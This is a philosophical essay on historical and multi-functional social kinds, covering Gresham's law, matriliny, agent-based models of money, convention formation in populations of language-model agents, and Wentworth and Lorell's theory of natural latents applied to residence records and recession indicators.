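Millikan (1999), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, gives two reasons why members of a kind may be alike. Members of an *eternal* kind are alike because of each member's own nature. A chemist who has measured the boiling point of one pure sample of diethyl ether knows the boiling point of every other, wherever it came from. Members of a *historical* kind are alike because they are copies of one another or of a common model, or because the same surroundings shaped them. Millikan's example is the 1969 Plymouth Valiant. Every Valiant had the same piston rings and door handles because the factory built them all from one plan, and the fenders of those kept outdoors tended to rust before the bodies did.

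*Reply to Boyd on Historical Kinds and the Special Sciences* compares this with photocopying. We can know why a photocopy is like the original without knowing what is on either.

For Millikan, similarity without a common reason is not enough to make a kind. The word "jade" covers two minerals, nephrite and jadeite, which resemble each other in many ways, but the resemblance has no single cause. A jeweller who infers something about jadeite from tests on nephrite may be right, but not because of anything in the nature of jade.

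Millikan counts ethnic, economic and vocational groups among the historical kinds. Their members train one another, follow the same customs and face the same pressure to conform, some of it from people who see them as members. Findings about such a group have exceptions, because members copy one another imperfectly, and there is no reason to expect the findings to hold among people the copying never reached. Social scientists can still generalise across radically different cultures by relying on human psychology, since humans are themselves a historical kind. But Millikan expects this to support only very broad generalisations, such as that hungry people look for food and that people develop some kind of economic system when conditions allow.

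### Driving on the right

Traffic rules fit Millikan's account well. According to Guala's *Social Kinds*, carriages and riders in Paris kept to the left before the French Revolution, while pedestrians walked on the right. The Revolution made everyone keep to the right, on the egalitarian principle that all travellers should follow the same rule. The French army adopted the rule, and Napoleon spread it across continental Europe, although the change was completed only in the twentieth century, after cars had arrived. The French army never reached Britain, where people still drive on the left.

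A learner that had seen traffic only in France could use this history to guess which side the Belgians use, but it would be wrong about the British. Studying roads, horses or human eyesight more closely would not help. It could still be fairly confident that the British all keep to one side. As in the contest over the field, the payoffs explain why people need some rule but not why they have this particular one.

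If all institutions were like this, social scientists could learn a great deal about each tradition but very little about societies in general.

### The No Miracles Argument

Some philosophers have argued that we should expect nothing better. Guala puts their reasoning into four steps and calls it the No Miracles Argument against social kinds:

1. Social properties are functional. What makes something money, or someone a king, is the job that it or he does.
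2. Things of very different make-up can do the same job.
3. It would be a miracle if things that had only such a job in common turned out to share any other property.
4. So it would be a miracle if there were any real social kinds.

The first two steps are hard to deny. Marriages help people cooperate in earning a living, raising children and caring for each other, but a marriage may be monogamous or polygamous, permanent or temporary, arranged or freely chosen. If all we know about Alex and Andrea is that they are married, we know little about how they live. Similarly, all eyes detect light, but a mammal's eye has one lens, and an insect's has many small optical units, each with its own connection to the nerves.

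Millikan's examples from biology support the third step. Fish, penguins, alligators and otters swim with very similar motions but use quite different bones and muscles. The motion evolved for a reason in each of them, but that gives us no reason to expect any further resemblance. Frogs also swim underwater, but with different motions from fish.

Guala rejects the third step because it treats each function separately. Monarchs typically perform rituals, settle disputes between local groups, collect taxes, make laws and lead armies. These jobs go together because a ruler who has to defend a territory also has to pay for its defence. Similarly, the rules for raising children affect the rules for passing on wealth, because children usually inherit.

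Suppose an institution has two jobs, and there are five ways of doing each. If the jobs don't affect each other, all 25 combinations can last, and knowing how a society does the first job doesn't help predict how it does the second. Now suppose the jobs interfere so much that only four of the 25 last, and that each of the four does the first job differently. Unrelated societies will keep ending up with one of those four, and anyone who learns how a society does the first job can work out how it does the second. Guala calls such institutions *multi-functional kinds*.

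Guala's reply would fail if the functions went together only by definition. Millikan discusses a claim by the philosopher David Papineau that every hot water heater has a thermostat. The one in her childhood home was a tank above a coal furnace, with no thermostat. Someone could refuse to call that a hot water heater, but then the claim would be true only because of how they used the words. Similarly, economists define money as whatever serves as a medium of exchange, a store of value and a unit of account, so nobody can discover that money does all three. Guala needs a regularity that isn't part of the definition, and both of his main cases have one.

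### Clipped coins

The first case is Gresham's law, which is roughly that bad money drives out good. Suppose a coin contains 5 grams of silver, and people have clipped a gram from half of the coins in a country. Legally, every coin is still worth the same in a shop. A woman with one coin of each sort buys a loaf that costs one coin. She pays with the clipped coin and keeps the whole one, because it has a quarter more silver in it. The baker does the same when he buys flour. Before long most of the coins in circulation are clipped, and most of the whole ones have been hoarded or melted down.

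Guala explains this as a conflict between using money for trade and using it for saving. People will accept a coin in trade only if it keeps its value, at least for a while. But when two coins buy the same things and one keeps its value better, people have a reason to save it and spend the other. The same conflict arises in countries with high inflation, where workers spend their wages as soon as they get them and save in a foreign currency. The law is informative because most people would probably guess that the better money circulates more. It also doesn't depend on copying, because the same thing would happen in a country that had never heard of another country's clipped coins.

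Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good, has many exceptions. It assumes that people want more rather than less and save part of what they have. It also fails if people are unsure whether the bad coins are legal tender, because a baker may then refuse a clipped coin or ask for more of them, and the customer has to pay with a whole one. Guala also notes that the law fails when more currency flows into a country than out of it. Friedrich Hayek thought that "as a mere empirical rule it is practically valueless". That seems right for a learner that has only memorised the law, but one that had recorded why people keep whole coins could often work out when the law would fail, even in a country whose coins it had never seen.

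### Husbands who go home

Guala's other case is matriliny, in which children belong to their mother's family and a man's heirs are typically his sister's children. Guala says that 20 to 25 per cent of the kinship systems anthropologists have recorded are matrilineal, with examples in North America, Central Africa and the Southern Pacific.

If all human societies were once matrilineal, as an older theory held, matriliny would be a historical kind, and the recent examples would be survivors that had not yet changed. Anthropologists have abandoned this theory because matriliny has appeared independently in different places and at different times. Genetic evidence from burials also counts against a single path of change. *Ancient DNA reveals a two-clanned matrilineal community in Neolithic China* compares the community it studies with a matrilineal elite at Chaco Canyon in North America between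 800 and 1300 CE. *Kinship Trouble* describes Bronze Age communities in Germany's Lech Valley that researchers think were patrilineal, and much later communities in Iron Age Britain where husbands seem to have moved to live with their wives' families.

Guala lists several traits that tend to go with matriliny. Matrilineal societies usually live by growing crops in gardens, and men and women share the work fairly equally. Husbands often move in with their wives' families (matrilocality), and divorce is common. Some of these societies also have unusual institutions such as "uncle fatherhood", in which a maternal uncle brings up the child, and "ghost marriage", in which a woman marries a dead man.

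Doug Jones, the anthropologist whose work on mixed parentage came up earlier, proposed an explanation that Guala uses to show how the functions interact. It starts with defence. Jones assumes that men handle politics and war, and that their strongest alliances are with male relatives. A village under attack can call on the men who grew up there. If their sisters' husbands have moved in from elsewhere, it can also quickly call on the husbands' brothers and cousins.

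But this arrangement weakens marriages. People marry outside their own families, so every husband is an outsider in his wife's household, and any land he has is back where he was born. He spends a lot of time there looking after the land and controlling his sisters. He becomes close to his sisters' children, who will inherit the land, and he may eventually stop returning to his wife. On this account, frequent divorce is a by-product of how these societies organise defence and property. Guala suggests that matriliny is less common than other systems because it is hard to keep wide alliances and stable households at the same time.

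### Checking the cluster

Counts of societies fit this explanation only partly. *Identifying post-marital residence patterns in prehistory* (Hrnčíř, Duda and colleagues, 2020) reports that wives move to their husbands' families in 71 per cent of societies and husbands move to their wives' families in 11 per cent. If Guala's figure for matriliny is right, at least 45 per cent of matrilineal societies cannot be matrilocal, even if every matrilocal society is matrilineal. The figures may come from different samples, and his may be too high, since *A worldwide view of matriliny* (Surowiec, Snyder and Creanza, 2019) describes both matriliny and matrilocality as relatively rare. Jones could also say that some societies kept matrilineal descent after they stopped being matrilocal. Still, someone who learns only that a society is matrilineal should not be very confident about where its husbands live.

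The Mosuo of southwest China are one exception. Brothers and sisters of three generations live together in large houses, and the men walk to their wives' houses at night and return afterwards. *Communal breeding promotes a matrilineal social system* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2013) explains this by women raising children together, not by defence. The argument, simplified, is that a man who stays at home and works on his sisters' farm helps children who are, on average, more closely related to him than the children on his wife's farm. His relatedness is one half to his own child and one quarter to a full sister's child. On his sisters' farm, every child he helps to feed is a niece or nephew, so the average is a quarter. If his wife shares her farm with two sisters, who have as many children as she does and feed them all from one store, only a third of the children there are his, and the average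 is a sixth.

If Jones is right about some matrilineal societies and Wu and colleagues are right about others, matriliny may be like jade, a single name for two different kinds of thing. Both explanations predict that men will invest in their sisters' children. But Jones's explanation implies that a long peace should weaken the system, while Wu and colleagues' implies that peace should make little difference as long as sisters keep farming together. A learner that had studied only one kind of matrilineal society could therefore be right about inheritance in the other kind but wrong about what would end matriliny there.

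Counting societies also runs into what anthropologists call Galton's problem. If settlers from one matrilineal village with gardens establish nine more like it, ten villages have both traits, but the traits came together independently only once. Researchers have addressed this with family trees of languages, but each tree covers only one language family. Surowiec and colleagues combined genetic and linguistic evidence into a single worldwide tree and used it to test whether descent changes along with traits such as farming, livestock, residence and inheritance. Their tree included 16 matrilineal populations, which is enough to detect a strong association but not to establish every trait on Guala's list.

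The link with farming has better support than most of the others. Anthropologists compared 68 Bantu- and Bantoid-speaking populations, allowing for their shared ancestry, and found evidence that matrilineal peoples who acquired cattle later became patrilineal or mixed. We would expect this if property and descent interact, although all 68 populations belong to one historical family. *A Phylogenetic Comparative Study of Bantu Kinship Terminology* found only limited support for the idea that words for relatives change along with social organisation, so a learner that knew only what people called their cousins could easily be wrong about who inherited the land.

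The link between house size and where couples live is perhaps the most striking, because nobody would define marriage by house size. In farming societies, couples tend to live with the wife's family (matrilocality) where houses average more than about 65 square metres, and with the husband's family where they are smaller. Hrnčíř and colleagues retested the link with methods that allow for shared ancestry and concluded that house size can help predict matrilocality. Presumably the houses are large because sisters bring up their families under one roof. An archaeologist could therefore infer something about marriage from the foundations of a village whose people left no writing and no known descendants.

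### One species

A defender of historical kinds could answer that every society in these examples consists of humans, and humans are a single historical kind. The woman with two coins and the husband far from his land want what they do because they inherited the same sorts of desires. On this view, Gresham's law holds in unrelated countries because their people share an ancestry.

Guala accepts this but thinks it answers a different question. Common ancestry explains why people everywhere face similar problems and why similar principles of behaviour apply to them. It doesn't explain why matriliny goes with frequent divorce and not with, say, large herds, because patrilineal peoples share that ancestry. The conflict between alliance and property does explain it, so an adviser needs to know about that conflict before changing an inheritance law.

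I think Guala is right about explanation. The two sides have less to disagree about when it comes to prediction, since a learner that will only ever meet human societies can rely on human desires everywhere. Their disagreement matters more when the agents aren't human. Millikan holds that human psychology and robot psychology must be separate sciences, unless engineers copied the principles of the robots' design from humans. If she is right, findings about human institutions should not extend to artificial agents except where such copying has occurred. If Guala's explanation is right, some of those findings might extend to any agents that must solve the same interacting problems under similar constraints.

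### Salt, fish and grain

Economists had a model of money they could try out on artificial agents well before language models existed. In *On Money as a Medium of Exchange* (Kiyotaki and Wright, 1989), people specialise in what they make and what they consume, meet in pairs at random, and trade only when each accepts what the other offers.

Three goods are enough to show how this can lead to money. Suppose farmers grow grain and want salt, fishers catch fish and want grain, and salt-makers produce salt and want fish. In any pair, only one wants what the other has, so no two of them can trade directly. Trade can start only if somebody accepts a good she doesn't want in order to pass it on. For example, a fisher can trade fish to a salt-maker for salt, then trade the salt to a farmer for grain, using the salt as a medium of exchange.

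Salt is a natural choice for money because it keeps longer than fish. Kiyotaki and Wright call an equilibrium "fundamental" if people prefer goods that are easy to store, except when they are offered what they want to consume. In a "speculative" equilibrium, some people accept a good that is harder to store because they expect to trade it away sooner. Farmers might take fish for grain, for instance, if they expected to meet a salt-maker soon. Even a useless token can circulate if everyone expects everyone else to accept it. According to a companion paper, *A Contribution to the Pure Theory of Money* (1989), this can remain true when using the token involves costs or taxes.

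Even if such equilibria exist, people still have to reach one. *Scale Invariance, Bounded Rationality and Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2009) notes that Kiyotaki and Wright do not explain how a barter economy could become one with money. In 1990 Ramon Marimon, Ellen McGrattan and Thomas Sargent studied the problem with simulated traders who learned by trial and error. Each trader had rules, such as "if you have grain and the other person has fish, accept", and a rule gained strength when following it had good results. Most of the simulated economies settled into an equilibrium, even when the traders started with random rules. Where several equilibria were possible, the economies reached only the fundamental one.

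The traders had to discover which good to use as money, but the designers had put them in a situation where they could eat only by using a medium of exchange. Górski's (2014) *Competition of Commodities for the Status of Money in an Agent-based Model* builds in more. Its agents decide what to accept partly by consulting a "market view" of each commodity, which the program calculates from everybody's earlier trades. One commodity becomes widely accepted for a long time until another replaces it, much like a change of currency. But the agents didn't have to find out what others would accept, because the program supplied that information.

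*Agent-based modeling and the sociology of money* (2025) criticises work in the Kiyotaki and Wright tradition for treating money as only a medium of exchange. This matters especially for Guala's argument because Gresham's law comes from a conflict between two functions of money, so a simulation that includes only one of them cannot show whether artificial agents would rediscover the law.

All these traders also have secure property. In the model, nobody can take a fisher's fish without her consent. The same was true when Michael Johanson and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents by reinforcement learning (rewarding them for what they consumed) in a simulated world of apples and bananas. The agents learned to barter, prices moved with supply and demand, and some agents began to carry fruit from places where it was cheap to places where it was expensive. But the agents did not have to discover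 ownership, because the software gave them a special action for offering a swap and carried out the exchange itself whenever two offers matched.

*Emergence of kinship structures and descent systems* applies a similar method to kinship. Its simulated families inherit traits and marriage preferences, and they cooperate with some families and compete with others. Over many generations they form clans with regular patterns of marriage and descent, some matrilineal and some patrilineal. The pattern depends on how much the families need cooperation and how strongly they compete for mates. This supports Guala's view that unrelated groups can arrive at the same few arrangements, though the designers built marriage and inheritance into the simulation.

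### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

Language models are a harder case, because engineers train them on text that people wrote. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether populations of language models would form conventions. In the main experiment, 24 agents ran on the same model. At each step the program picked two agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see the letters and scores from its last five encounters. The prompt told it to maximise its own points given what the other player did, but didn't mention that it belonged to a population.

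Populations of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents each settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round. Llama 2, the oldest of the four models, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did populations choosing from all 26 letters. The researchers built in the need for a convention, a list of candidates and a scoring system, but they didn't choose the letter.

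The agents could probably have coordinated without so much training text about people coordinating, since a simple simulation with no language model, in which agents just remember which words have worked, produced much the same curve. The training text may have had more influence on which letter they settled on. When the whole alphabet was available, the population always settled on A, because individual agents overwhelmingly chose it from the start.

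But a population could also have a preference that its members lacked. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 agents could choose only the letters Q and M. They chose M 50.8 per cent of the time on their first turn, which is not significantly different from chance, and 56 per cent of the time by the third. The reason was an asymmetry in how they reacted to failure. Agents that had failed with M and then Q went back to M in 85 per cent of cases, while those that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q in only 45 per cent. More agents then met partners who were using M, and the letter spread.

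The researchers also planted agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it would take to overturn an established convention. Experiments with people suggest that about a quarter of a group is enough. In one of the Llama 3 tests, one planted agent among 48 was enough, but one of the Llama 2 tests required two thirds of the population. Llama 3.1 agents that had settled on the weaker letter abandoned it without any planted agents.

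These results fit Millikan's account better than they may seem to. Each population consisted of copies of one model, and different models favoured different letters when they had ten to choose from. The letter that wins among Llama 3.1 agents should therefore also win in another population of Llama 3.1 agents, but there is no reason to expect it to win among Claude agents, just as a finding about which side of the road people drive on in France doesn't hold for Britain. However, populations of every model settled on some letter, and so did the simulation that used no language model.

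Testing Guala's claim would require a different experiment, because agreeing on a letter solves only one problem, so the letter has no second function that could conflict with the first. The agents would have to use the same few objects to trade, save and defend their property. They would also need to be able to shave metal off a coin or steal another agent's fish.

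## When two learners must arrive at the same category

The language models that settled on one letter earned points for matching, but an AI that learns about permanent residents from a country's records gets no reward for sharing a concept with the officials who keep those records. Wentworth and Lorell ask when the concepts of two such learners must still translate into each other, even if neither knows how the other's model works.

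### Alice, Bob and what they both see

Their two learners, Alice and Bob, observe the same part of the world and agree on how to divide it into at least two observations, X₁ and X₂. These might be readings from two corners of a room or two batches of coin flips. Each learner has a model that assigns a probability to every combination of observations, and both models assign the same probabilities:

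P[X₁, X₂ | Alice's model] = P[X₁, X₂ | Bob's model]

No observation of X₁ and X₂ would favour either model over the other, but the models may explain the observations differently. A doctor and a faith healer might predict equally well which fevers will spread through a family, though one thinks of germs and the other of curses. Each model contains a latent variable, Λᴬ for Alice and Λᴮ for Bob, which the learner never observes but uses to explain what it does observe.

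A latent Λ *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if someone who knows Λ can learn nothing more about X₂ from X₁. In symbols, the observations are independent given Λ:

P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] × P[X₂ | Λ]

Suppose someone rolls a die of unknown bias many times. The early rolls help to predict the later ones, but only because they give evidence about the bias. Anyone who already knew the bias could ignore the early rolls, so the bias mediates between the early and later rolls. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both Λᴬ and Λᴮ mediate, since a learner's model is normally meant to explain why its observations go together.

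A latent is *redundant* if each observation is enough to work it out alone, so that there are functions f₁ and f₂ for which

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A viewer can tell the colour of a bicycle from any one small patch of a photograph of it, so the colour is redundant over those patches.

A *natural latent* has two properties, mediation and redundancy. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. A thermometer in any sizeable region gives the same reading (redundancy), and someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about the molecules in one region from those in a distant one (mediation). Mediation ensures that the latent includes everything the observations have in common, and redundancy ensures that it includes nothing else.

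### Why the latents must match

Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that any mediating latent determines any redundant latent. Let Λ mediate between X₁ and X₂, and let Λ′ be redundant, so that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Given any value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Both equal Λ′, so Λ′ is independent of itself given Λ. This is possible only if Λ′ is constant once Λ is fixed, so each value of Λ goes with exactly one value of Λ′.

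Bob's latent mediates by assumption. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so it is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent Bob has. If Bob's latent is also natural, each is a function of the other, and the two differ only in how they label the same information.

The second theorem is that Alice has this guarantee only if her latent is natural. Bob could use the first observation, X₁, as his latent, because X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂. He could equally use X₂. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, she must be able to work it out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is what redundancy means.

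Real observations seldom meet either condition exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove approximate versions. They measure errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The mediation error, ε_med, is how much X₁ still reveals about X₂ to someone who knows the latent. The redundancy error, ε_red, is how much uncertainty about the latent remains for someone who has seen only one of the observations. The uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains for someone who knows Bob's is then at most

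ε_med + 2ε_red

Their worked example is a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same median. Someone who has seen only the second batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. As a rough check, Wentworth and Lorell note that a thousand flips fix the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt only for biases within 0.03 of one half. Those make up about 6 per cent of the possibilities, and each leaves about one bit of doubt, which gives an average of about 0.06 bits.

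By the theorem, anyone who knows the bias has at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about Carol's median. The theorem doesn't limit how uncertain someone who knows only the median can be about the bias. If heads won both times, the median doesn't show whether they won by 510 to 490 or by 990 to 10, and the first batch still helps to predict the second. A learner could therefore translate *bias* into *which side usually wins*, but could not recover *bias* from the coarser concept alone.

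### Residence status in three files

Wentworth and Lorell's examples are gases, dice and coins. The following application to a legal status is not theirs, and its figures are invented.

Suppose that half the people who apply for permanent residence get it, and let S be the official decision, yes or no. The tax office, the person's employer and her bank each keep a file that lists her as a resident or not. Each clerk makes mistakes at a rate e, independently of the others. Given S, the files are independent, so S mediates exactly. Its redundancy error is the uncertainty that one file leaves:

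H(S | one file) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

| | Clerks wrong 1% of the time | Clerks wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about S after reading one file | 0.08 bits | 0.72 bits |
| How often two files disagree | 2% | 32% |
| Information that two files share | 0.86 bits | 0.10 bits |
| Most uncertainty about S that Bob's latent can leave | 0.16 bits | 1.44 bits |

Suppose the clerks are careful and Alice uses S as her latent, while Bob, who has never heard of the immigration office, uses a different one. As long as Bob's latent accounts for the agreement between the files, anyone who knew it could work out S nearly every time. For example, Bob might treat the bank's file as the truth, which would leave 0.08 bits of uncertainty about S. If the clerks are careless, the theorem guarantees nothing, because its limit of 1.44 bits is more than the one bit of uncertainty there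 was to begin with.

*Calculating natural latents via resampling* argues that, in general, redundancy over two or three variables is enough to show that two learners' latents match. So if the tax office and the bank record the status carefully, and both learners see those records, the argument holds however many landlords and libraries record it badly.

The calculation does not depend on what the status is for. If the immigration office tossed a coin for each applicant, marked her "blue" or "green", and sent the result to the three offices, which filed it and never looked at it again, all the figures in the table would stay the same. Two learners reading the files would still have to arrive at *blue*, although on Khalidi's view *blue* is not a natural kind, because only convention joins its properties. Someone who read "blue" in an applicant's bank file could predict "blue" in her employer's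 file, but nothing else about her.

So a natural latent need not be a natural kind. A latent is natural over particular observations, and a learner that saw people's wages and addresses but none of the files would have no use for *blue*. *Blue* is natural over the files because of copying, which also makes the members of Millikan's historical kinds alike. Bureaucracies copy a great deal, which helps a learner that reads their records, but it may learn categories that are useful only for predicting other records.

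### A mistake in the register

Now suppose that the bank and the employer both copy people's status perfectly from a central register, rather than hearing from the immigration office directly, and that a clerk has entered 1 per cent of the decisions in the register wrongly. Each file is still right 99 times in 100, so it leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about S. But S no longer mediates exactly. Someone who knows that the office granted a woman residence and sees that her bank lists her as a non-resident can infer that her employer does too. The mediation error is also 0.08 bits, and it would be 0.72 if the register were wrong in 20 per cent of cases.

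The entry in the register, by contrast, now meets both conditions exactly. Either file reveals it, and once someone knows it, neither file gives any further information about the other. Alice and Bob must therefore share the concept *listed as resident*. It coincides with *granted residence* for 99 people in 100. The hundredth may be a woman who completed the procedure and received her letter but cannot get a job because the register doesn't list her. Both learners form a category that leaves her out, although the law includes her, and more files copied from the register would not show them the difference. In Haslanger's terms, *listed as resident* is also the operative concept of the employers who turn her away.

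Alice and Bob could discover the difference if they also had the office's letters, which would disagree with the files in some cases. So whether learners recover the legal category depends partly on whether their observations come from the decision independently of one another. Ten databases that all drew on one register would count as a single source.

### Reading a recession

A learner has to infer a recession from indicators such as output, orders and unemployment, because no office decides that an economy will enter one and sends the decision to factories. Any of these indicators can also change for other reasons. Suppose that the odds of a recession are again even, to keep the arithmetic the same, and that each indicator points the right way 80 per cent of the time. One indicator leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, as a careless clerk's file does. Ten indicators with independent errors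 leave about 0.07 bits, slightly less than a careful clerk's file. A learner with twenty indicators can therefore treat ten of them as X₁ and the other ten as X₂. Recession is then nearly redundant, and by the theorem another learner's latent can leave at most about 0.13 bits of uncertainty about it.

Wentworth and Lorell use the same method for the die. A single roll gives little information about the bias, but 500 rolls give a lot, so they compare the first 500 rolls with the second 500. Two large batches also give a tighter guarantee than a thousand single rolls, because the error bound gets worse as the number of separate observations grows. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* gives an example from finance. If a trader estimates market conditions from half the companies in a share index, then learning one more company's share price should hardly change her estimate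 of another's.

Batches also help when indicators affect one another directly. If car factories lay off workers, unemployment rises and steel orders fall, whether or not there is a recession. Putting car employment and steel orders in the same batch keeps this link from counting against mediation. But the batches must not share errors. If one agency seasonally adjusts all twenty figures with the same faulty method, the second batch adds little information to the first. Real indicators almost certainly share some errors, so 0.07 bits is optimistic.

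On these figures, learners could converge on *recession* about as closely as on *permanent resident*, but they would need ten times as many observations. *Recession* would no longer be the harder one to learn if governments announced recessions and banks wrote the announcement into their contracts. A learner could then read *officially a recession* from a single contract, just as it reads *listed as resident* from a single file.

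### The last half bit

Even rare clerical errors rule out an exact match. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, published in June 2026, considers two copies of a fair coin toss, where a fresh toss replaces the second copy with a probability of 1 per cent. The copies still share 0.955 bits, but every combination of heads and tails can now occur, so there is no informative rule that Alice can apply to her copy and Bob to his with a certainty of getting the same answer. The amount of information they can both extract with certainty falls from one bit to zero. The same is true of the residence files as soon as any clerk can make a mistake, so the approximate versions of the theorems matter more than the exact ones.

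A sequel from July 2026, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, works out how small the errors can be. It measures redundancy error slightly differently, as what the second observation would still reveal about the latent to someone who had already seen the first. Call this the remainder. For any latent and any pair of observations, the two remainders add up to

(information the latent carries about both observations) − (information the observations share) + (mediation error)

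In the residence case with careful clerks, S carries 0.98 bits about the pair of files, the files share 0.86 bits, and the mediation error is zero. The remainders add up to 0.12 bits, or 0.06 for each file. No other latent that fully explained the agreement between the files could have a smaller total remainder. The information theorist Aaron Wyner proved in 1975 that, for two yes-or-no observations related in this way, a bit with independent errors is the simplest complete explanation. The remainder approaches zero as the clerks make fewer errors.

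For continuous quantities, the remainder does not shrink as the observations become more alike. If both observations follow a bell curve and the latent fully explains their correlation, the remainder for each rises towards half a bit, and drops to zero only when the observations are identical. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* shows the same thing with a die. Alice and Bob each see an equally long run of rolls. However long the runs are, adding Bob's to Alice's would double her sample and halve the variance of her estimate of the die's bias, which gives her another half a bit of information.

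Two economists with separate data on the depth of a recession are in the same position. They will never have exactly the same estimate, but this need not matter much. When the correlation between the observations is 0.99, the latent carries nearly four bits of information about them, so the missing half bit concerns the finer details. The learners can also accept a latent that explains slightly less. In one case in the post, a latent that explained 7 per cent less reduced the remainder by 40 per cent.

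A constitutive rule usually produces a yes or a no. For example, a person either is a permanent resident or isn't. Such an answer survives copying far better than a matter of degree, and the post similarly suggests in a note that this may be part of why symbolic language and the genetic code are discrete. Wentworth and Lorell have offered $500 for an answer to an open question in the theory, whether a latent that follows from the observations by a fixed rule can always do about as well as one that includes some randomness. The post settles this only for bell curves.

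### A rule that takes 200 bits

The theorems show that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, but they don't show that Bob has Alice's concept. Bob might have memorised every file in the country. His memory would then determine who was a resident, just as a telephone directory determines the most common surname in a town, even if he had never sorted people into residents and others.

Saving storage is a reason to expect that a second learner would arrive at the same category. Suppose a rule takes 200 bits to store, about as much as 25 letters of plain text, and saves half a bit each time the learner records or predicts a case. After 400 cases, the rule has saved as many bits as it takes to store. A learner that meets 300 cases is 50 bits better off without it, while one that meets 10,000 saves a net 4,800 bits.

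In the residence example, a learner that stores two files for each person needs two bits per person if it treats the files as unrelated. Using the concept *resident* saves the 0.86 bits that the files share, so a concept that takes 200 bits to store gives a net saving after 233 people. With careless clerks, the concept saves only 0.10 bits per person, and a net saving takes about 2,100 people. If ten careful offices keep files, it saves about 8.2 bits per person, and 25 people are enough. Every office that copies a status makes the concept of that status more useful. The word "property" is useful for a similar reason, as Hindriks and Guala argued.

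Wentworth and Lorell argue informally, without proving it, that learners should tend to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between observations, so a system with limited capacity that must predict some observations from others should tend to use it. It is also the largest redundant variable, so a system that must not depend too heavily on any single input should tend to track it.

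*Abstractions are not Natural* uses the point about storage as an objection. It describes a game on a grid of 36 squares in which a player earns points for making the top half black and the bottom half white. One program lists what to do at each of the 36 squares. Another defines *top half* and *bottom half* and applies one instruction to each. Both programs play perfectly, but only the shorter one has the concepts. If a designer penalises long programs, the learner acquires *top half*, and otherwise it may not. The post concludes that when learners converge, the cause is almost entirely similarities between them rather than any structure in the world.

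The post argues that learners must also have similar goals. If a second player earns points for whitening the outer rim and blackening the middle, it will need *rim* and *middle* and have no use for *top half*. The same seems true in a village, where a bailiff has to know who owns each cow but a cattle thief mainly has to know which barns are unguarded. Sensors and experience also matter. A learner with a black-and-white camera cannot form *blue*, and someone on North Sentinel Island, whose people avoid contact with outsiders, has presumably never formed *laptop*.

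In a reply under the post, Wentworth agreed that the learners need mostly the same environment. He disagreed about sensors, because humans cannot see radio waves or infrared light but developed concepts of both as their abilities grew. He accepted that he could be wrong about goals and constraints, and said that one of the clearest ways to refute the hypothesis would be to find capable learners with different goals that failed to converge. But the environment must reward general abilities and the learners must actually acquire them, since a narrower learner would use only some of the natural concepts. He also predicted that these concepts form a discrete set, so even weak learners should not end up spread along a continuum.

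This makes the hypothesis harder to refute with small examples like the grid, where a list of 36 instructions is enough. It also narrows what the hypothesis predicts. A system that only approves loans has little reason to acquire the full concept of ownership, however natural the concept is, but one that helps with contracts, deliveries and disputes has far more reason to, because it would encounter the same facts about ownership in all three.

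### Learners that nearly agree

All of this assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about the observations. Their models may differ internally, and the conditions on their latents may hold only roughly. In the online discussion of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the result is not robust when the predictions agree only approximately, though they have partial ways around the problem.

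*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an earlier piece by the theory's developers, gives a counterexample. In a version retold with files, two offices each hold a million yes-or-no records. Alice is almost certain that the second office copied the first, and Bob is almost certain that the two sets of records are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. By a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, the two learners are only about 50 bits apart, which is tiny compared with a million. Yet Alice's natural latent contains all million records, and Bob's contains nothing, because on his view the offices have nothing in common to explain.

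The example is less damaging than it looks. After seeing the first office, Alice and Bob expect very different things of the second, and about fifty matching records would bring Bob to even odds. A commenter on the post made the related point that the two learners believe they live in very different worlds, and that slightly different training data, or a language model's text and a person's experience, probably do not differ in this way. That is plausible, but it is an unproven judgement about typical cases.

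The post also offers a partial repair. Each learner could replace its arbitrary natural latent with one built by resampling, which means redrawing each observation at random given the others. In the example, the resampled latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they contain, but the learners come within about 100 bits of agreeing on what each value implies about the records. There is also a general bound, though it weakens as the number of observations grows. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* instead considers a latent that stays approximately natural however several models are weighted in an average. Such a latent is approximately natural in each model. If a trading firm averaged several models of share prices, for example, an intern's model that drew prices at random would fail this test, because giving it more weight would break the link between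 one price and another.

### Dividing the files and finding the key

Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide what they see. Suppose Alice sorts files by person and compares the bank's entry for one woman with her employer's. The two entries have her residency status in common. Bob sorts files by office and compares one half of the bank's files with the other. The two halves have in common the proportion of the bank's customers who are residents. The woman's status and this proportion are both natural latents over the same files, but neither can be translated into the other.

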